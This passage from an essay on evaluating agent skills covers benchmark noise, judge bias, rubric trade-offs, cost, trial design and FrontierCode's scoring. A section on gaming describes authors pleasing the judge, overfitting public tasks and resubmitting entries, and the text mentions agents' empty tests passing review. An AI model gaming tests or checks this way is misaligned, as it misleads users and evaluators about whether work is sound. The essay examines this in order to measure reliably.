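When a skill comes first on a benchmark but a user gets better work from another, the simplest explanation is noise in either result. Repeating both comparisons with new runs and, if possible, new tasks would show whether the disagreement persists. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the public skill ranked most relevant did worse than at least one of the next four in 16 of 69 comparisons. But with three runs per skill and four alternatives that could score higher, some of those 16 results were probably due to chance.

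If the disagreement persists, the judge's bias may be responsible. A judge may reward long answers, neat headings or the style of its own model family. People or judges from other companies can check this by rating the same outputs without being told which skill produced them. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) reports a judge that passed this check. Five people compared each pair of outputs, one made with skills and one without. They preferred the output made with skills in 136 of 200 ratings and the other in 23, and called 41 ties. The margins were also generally wider in the fields where the automatic judge had measured larger gains. This supports the judge's finding that the skills helped, but not its ranking of one skill against another.

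People will also disagree with an accurate judge if the rubric omits something they value. As with trained models, having a stronger judge mark the work against the same rubric helps to show whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. If it seems to be the rubric, the next step is to ask people why they prefer the other skill's work, turn their reasons into a criterion and apply it to new outputs. METR could tell poor style from broken code because its maintainers gave such reasons when they rejected a fix.

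The benchmark may also have used a different agent or different tasks from the user's. To find out which difference matters, the user can run the benchmark's tasks with their own agent, then their own tasks with the benchmark's agent. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) shows how much the mix of tasks can matter. It tested 31 public skills for web development on 50 projects, each with 20 tasks in a fixed order. Four models attempted the projects with and without matching skills, and fixed tests checked the work. On average, the skills lowered the share of tasks passed within two attempts by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

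Skills lowered scores most consistently on easy tasks, by 4.0 to 10.7 points. On moderately difficult tasks, they raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 11.7 points, although the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 24.3. The same skill could therefore look useful on a hard benchmark but harmful in a job of mostly easy tasks. Yang and Fan think a skill can hurt on easy tasks by locking in small choices, such as the text on a button, that the agent would otherwise vary on its second attempt.

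The effects also differed between models, with correlations of at most 0.12, so a skill's measured gain on one model barely predicted its gain on another. Noise may account for part of this, because if chance dominates each measured effect, the correlations will be near zero even when a skill truly helps every model equally.

Finally, people may disagree about what is useful. Separate scores can reveal that disagreement, but more runs and better judges will not settle it. Ying and colleagues' results for presentations are an example. The last column averages two scores, one for including everything requested and one for staying faithful to the source.

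| Skill | Overall | Visual design | Completeness and fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ppt-master | 4.27 | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| anthropics-pptx | 4.20 | 3.65 | 4.46 |
| minimax-pptx | 4.09 | 3.47 | 4.40 |
| No skill | 4.04 | 3.20 | 4.54 |
| powerpoint-pptx | 4.03 | 3.25 | 4.47 |
| pptx-manipulation | 4.02 | 3.29 | 4.43 |
| frontend-slides | 3.96 | 3.52 | 4.24 |

All six skills improved the design and slightly lowered the content score. The trade-off is clearest for frontend-slides, which limits how much can go on a slide and so leaves things out when the source is dense. A salesperson might choose ppt-master, while an analyst who needs every figure on the slides might reasonably use no skill.

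Experts can also disagree about the rubric itself. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three financial analysts compared expert-written and automatically generated rubrics for 45 questions. All three mostly preferred the generated rubrics, but they made exceptions for opposite reasons. Two tended to choose the experts' rubric when the generated one also scored intermediate steps. The third chose the experts' rubric only on a benchmark where it scored every step and the generated one did not.

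#### Which of these are gaming

A skill's author can exploit a benchmark by adding whatever the judge likes and neglecting whatever the rubric leaves out. If the tasks are public, the author can also write a skill that works on those tasks and little else. If the benchmark accepts repeated entries and shows only the best, the author can exploit noise by entering many times. But all of these mismatches between score and usefulness also occur when nobody is trying to exploit them. METR's results could have arisen without anyone gaming SWE-bench, because its tests never checked whether the code was tidy.

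The developer of ppt-master may care more about design than the analyst does, which would be a difference in values rather than an attempt to game the benchmark.

### Choosing a skill

*SkillAudit* (2026) divides the decision to install a particular skill into what the skill adds to the agent's existing ability, what it costs and whether it is safe. A ranking is most useful for making a shortlist. When two skills' scores are within a few points of each other and the benchmark gives no evidence that the gap is real, the user can treat them as tied and choose the cheaper or safer one.

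The next step is to run a small trial with and without the skill. *How to Evaluate Agent Skills (And Why You Should)* (Shah, 2026) recommends a task that the agent can finish in one run, with a single output file and a fixed program that passes or fails it. The user compares the results first and then the time taken. Shah tried this with five models. A skill for extracting figures from financial reports raised the number of passes from 9 to 10 out of 10, and one for combining a spreadsheet with a PDF raised it from 7 to 8. Shah describes the first skill as a safety net, but one extra pass in ten could easily be luck.

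The user can work out roughly how convincing such a trial is. As in a comparison of two agents, only tasks on which the two runs have different results count. If the skill makes no difference, each of these is equally likely to favour either side, so the chance that all d of them favour the skill is

1 / 2ᵈ

By chance alone, a skill would win both of two untied tasks 1 time in 4, and all of five 1 time in 32. If a skill wins on two tasks and ties on the rest, the user should try more tasks before relying on it. Five wins and no losses are fairly good evidence, provided the user chose the tasks in advance and did not stop as soon as the skill was ahead.

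The trial should resemble ordinary use. In Ying and colleagues' study, agents opened an installed skill about 48% of the time, and 94% when told to use it. A user who doesn't plan to mention the skill in every request shouldn't mention it in the trial. For work that no program can check, such as a presentation, a colleague can compare the two outputs blind.

Cost can change the answer even when the skill works. If a skill adds c dollars to each task and raises the success rate by L percentage points, it pays for itself when a successful task is worth more than

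100 × c / L

Suppose a task costs $0.50 without a skill and $1.50 with it, and the skill raises the success rate by 4 percentage points. The extra dollar is worth paying only if a success is worth more than $25. If the gain were 40 points, the threshold would be $2.50. This calculation leaves out the time people spend checking and repairing bad work, which often costs more than the tokens.

A skill's usefulness also depends on how much work it leaves behind. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a generic skill scored highest for completing tasks, but it used the most tokens and caused the most rewriting of code, which someone has to review. Skills can save money too, since in Tessl's study a cheap model with skills completed about as many of its goals as an expensive one without them.

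### Publishing a ranking

Publishing more than a single score for each skill can prevent much of this confusion. Uncertainty intervals around the differences between skills would show which skills are effectively tied. Separate scores for following the skill and for the finished result would let users decide which matters more. A baseline score for the same agent without any skill would show whether even the top-scoring skill is worth installing.

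LH-Bench does part of this. Gupta and Chandwani report one score for how the agent worked and another for the web page it produced. On the page score, Codex with GPT-5.2 Pro came first with 4.27 out of 5, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had 4.19, with a 95% interval of ±0.28. They give an interval for one setup from each of the three companies, but not for the leader, whose score comes from only 18 runs. The table therefore gives no good reason to prefer the leader.

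A score is also easier to use if the benchmark connects it to a decision. Lau and colleagues asked bankers how close each piece of work was to something they would send, then chose the passing score that best separated work needing at most light edits from the rest. GPT-5.4 passed on 16% of tasks. That pass rate is far more useful to a bank than an average score of about half the points. A skill registry could set a threshold the same way by asking a few people who do the job to rate a sample of outputs.

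*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that builds maintainers' standards into its scoring. The benchmark comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and has 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects. The maintainers of those projects divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and lesser points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero, and the others are scored as a weighted sum. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Version 1.1 still combines held-out tests with a rubric written by maintainers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

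Before release, each FrontierCode task's author tries to break its scoring by writing a lazy or wrong solution that might pass and a valid but unexpected one that might be rejected. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores spread out as they should. One automatic check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. That check would have caught the empty tests in *Merged, Not Measured*.

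Strict blockers are also risky because they can give zero to a solution that some users would find useful. One task requires a function that prints warnings. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was the same, but the solution got zero because a later change to the function wouldn't affect those lines. This matters to a maintainer but not to someone who needs a script for one afternoon. Publishing the score on each criterion would let both find the result that applies to them.

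### Deciding when to stop tuning

A skill's author needs at least two sets of tasks besides the ones used for editing. After every few edits, the author runs the current version on the first set. When results on that set stop improving, the author should stop editing and go back to the version that did best on it, even if the rubric score is still rising. In Nie and colleagues' spreadsheet experiment, an author who used the unfamiliar workbooks for this check would have stopped halfway through. But every decision based on the first set also tunes the skill to it a little, so the author should save the second set for one final test.

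A single disappointing check may be noise, so a practical rule is to wait for two in a row before stopping, and to repeat each task several times if the budget allows. The author should also run the tasks without any skill, for comparison.

Shortening a skill can help as much as adding to it. Yang and Fan gave agents an irrelevant skill of the same length as the matching one, a control that SkillsBench lacks. The irrelevant skill lowered Claude Sonnet 4's results by 3.3 points, which accounts for most of the 4.2 points the model lost with the matching skill. With GPT-5.1, the irrelevant skill made almost no difference (0.2 points), so the 1.3-point loss from the matching skill came mainly from its content. An author could therefore start by shortening a skill that hurts a model like Sonnet, but by checking the advice in one that hurts a model like GPT-5.1.

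The author can find out which text to cut by removing one part at a time and running the tasks again. Yang and Fan did this with five skill-project pairs in which the skill had helped. Warnings about what not to do contributed 3.1 points on average, while code examples took up the most space and contributed nothing measurable. But the intervals are wide, and the examples helped the three models other than Sonnet by 4.2 points, so the result supports testing each part more than it supports deleting every example.

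### When the top rubric score is the right choice

Sometimes following a procedure is the result the user wants. One of Shah's tasks was to list the serious security flaws in the outside packages a program uses. The skill told agents to use a fixed, offline copy of the vulnerability database, keep only the two most severe categories and take severity scores from sources in a set order. Agents passed all 10 runs with the skill, compared with 0 of 10 without it, and took less than half the time. Much of that gap probably comes from rules an agent could not have guessed. But a security team that has to produce the same report every time needs those rules, so for that team the adherence score measures usefulness well.

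A rubric can also catch lapses that cause harm too rarely for a trial to detect. Suppose a procedure requires a backup before every change to a database, and skipping the backup causes a serious loss once in 1,000 runs. A trial of 50 runs without the backup has about a 95% chance of showing no such loss. A test of the finished work would then show no benefit from a skill that makes agents take the backup, while a rubric that checks for the backup would record every lapse.

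When an organisation requires a particular procedure, the top score is the right guide only if every skill is marked against that procedure. Rubrics drawn from each skill's own text don't meet this condition. Mandatory steps also have to be conditions for passing, so that points earned elsewhere can't make up for a skipped backup.
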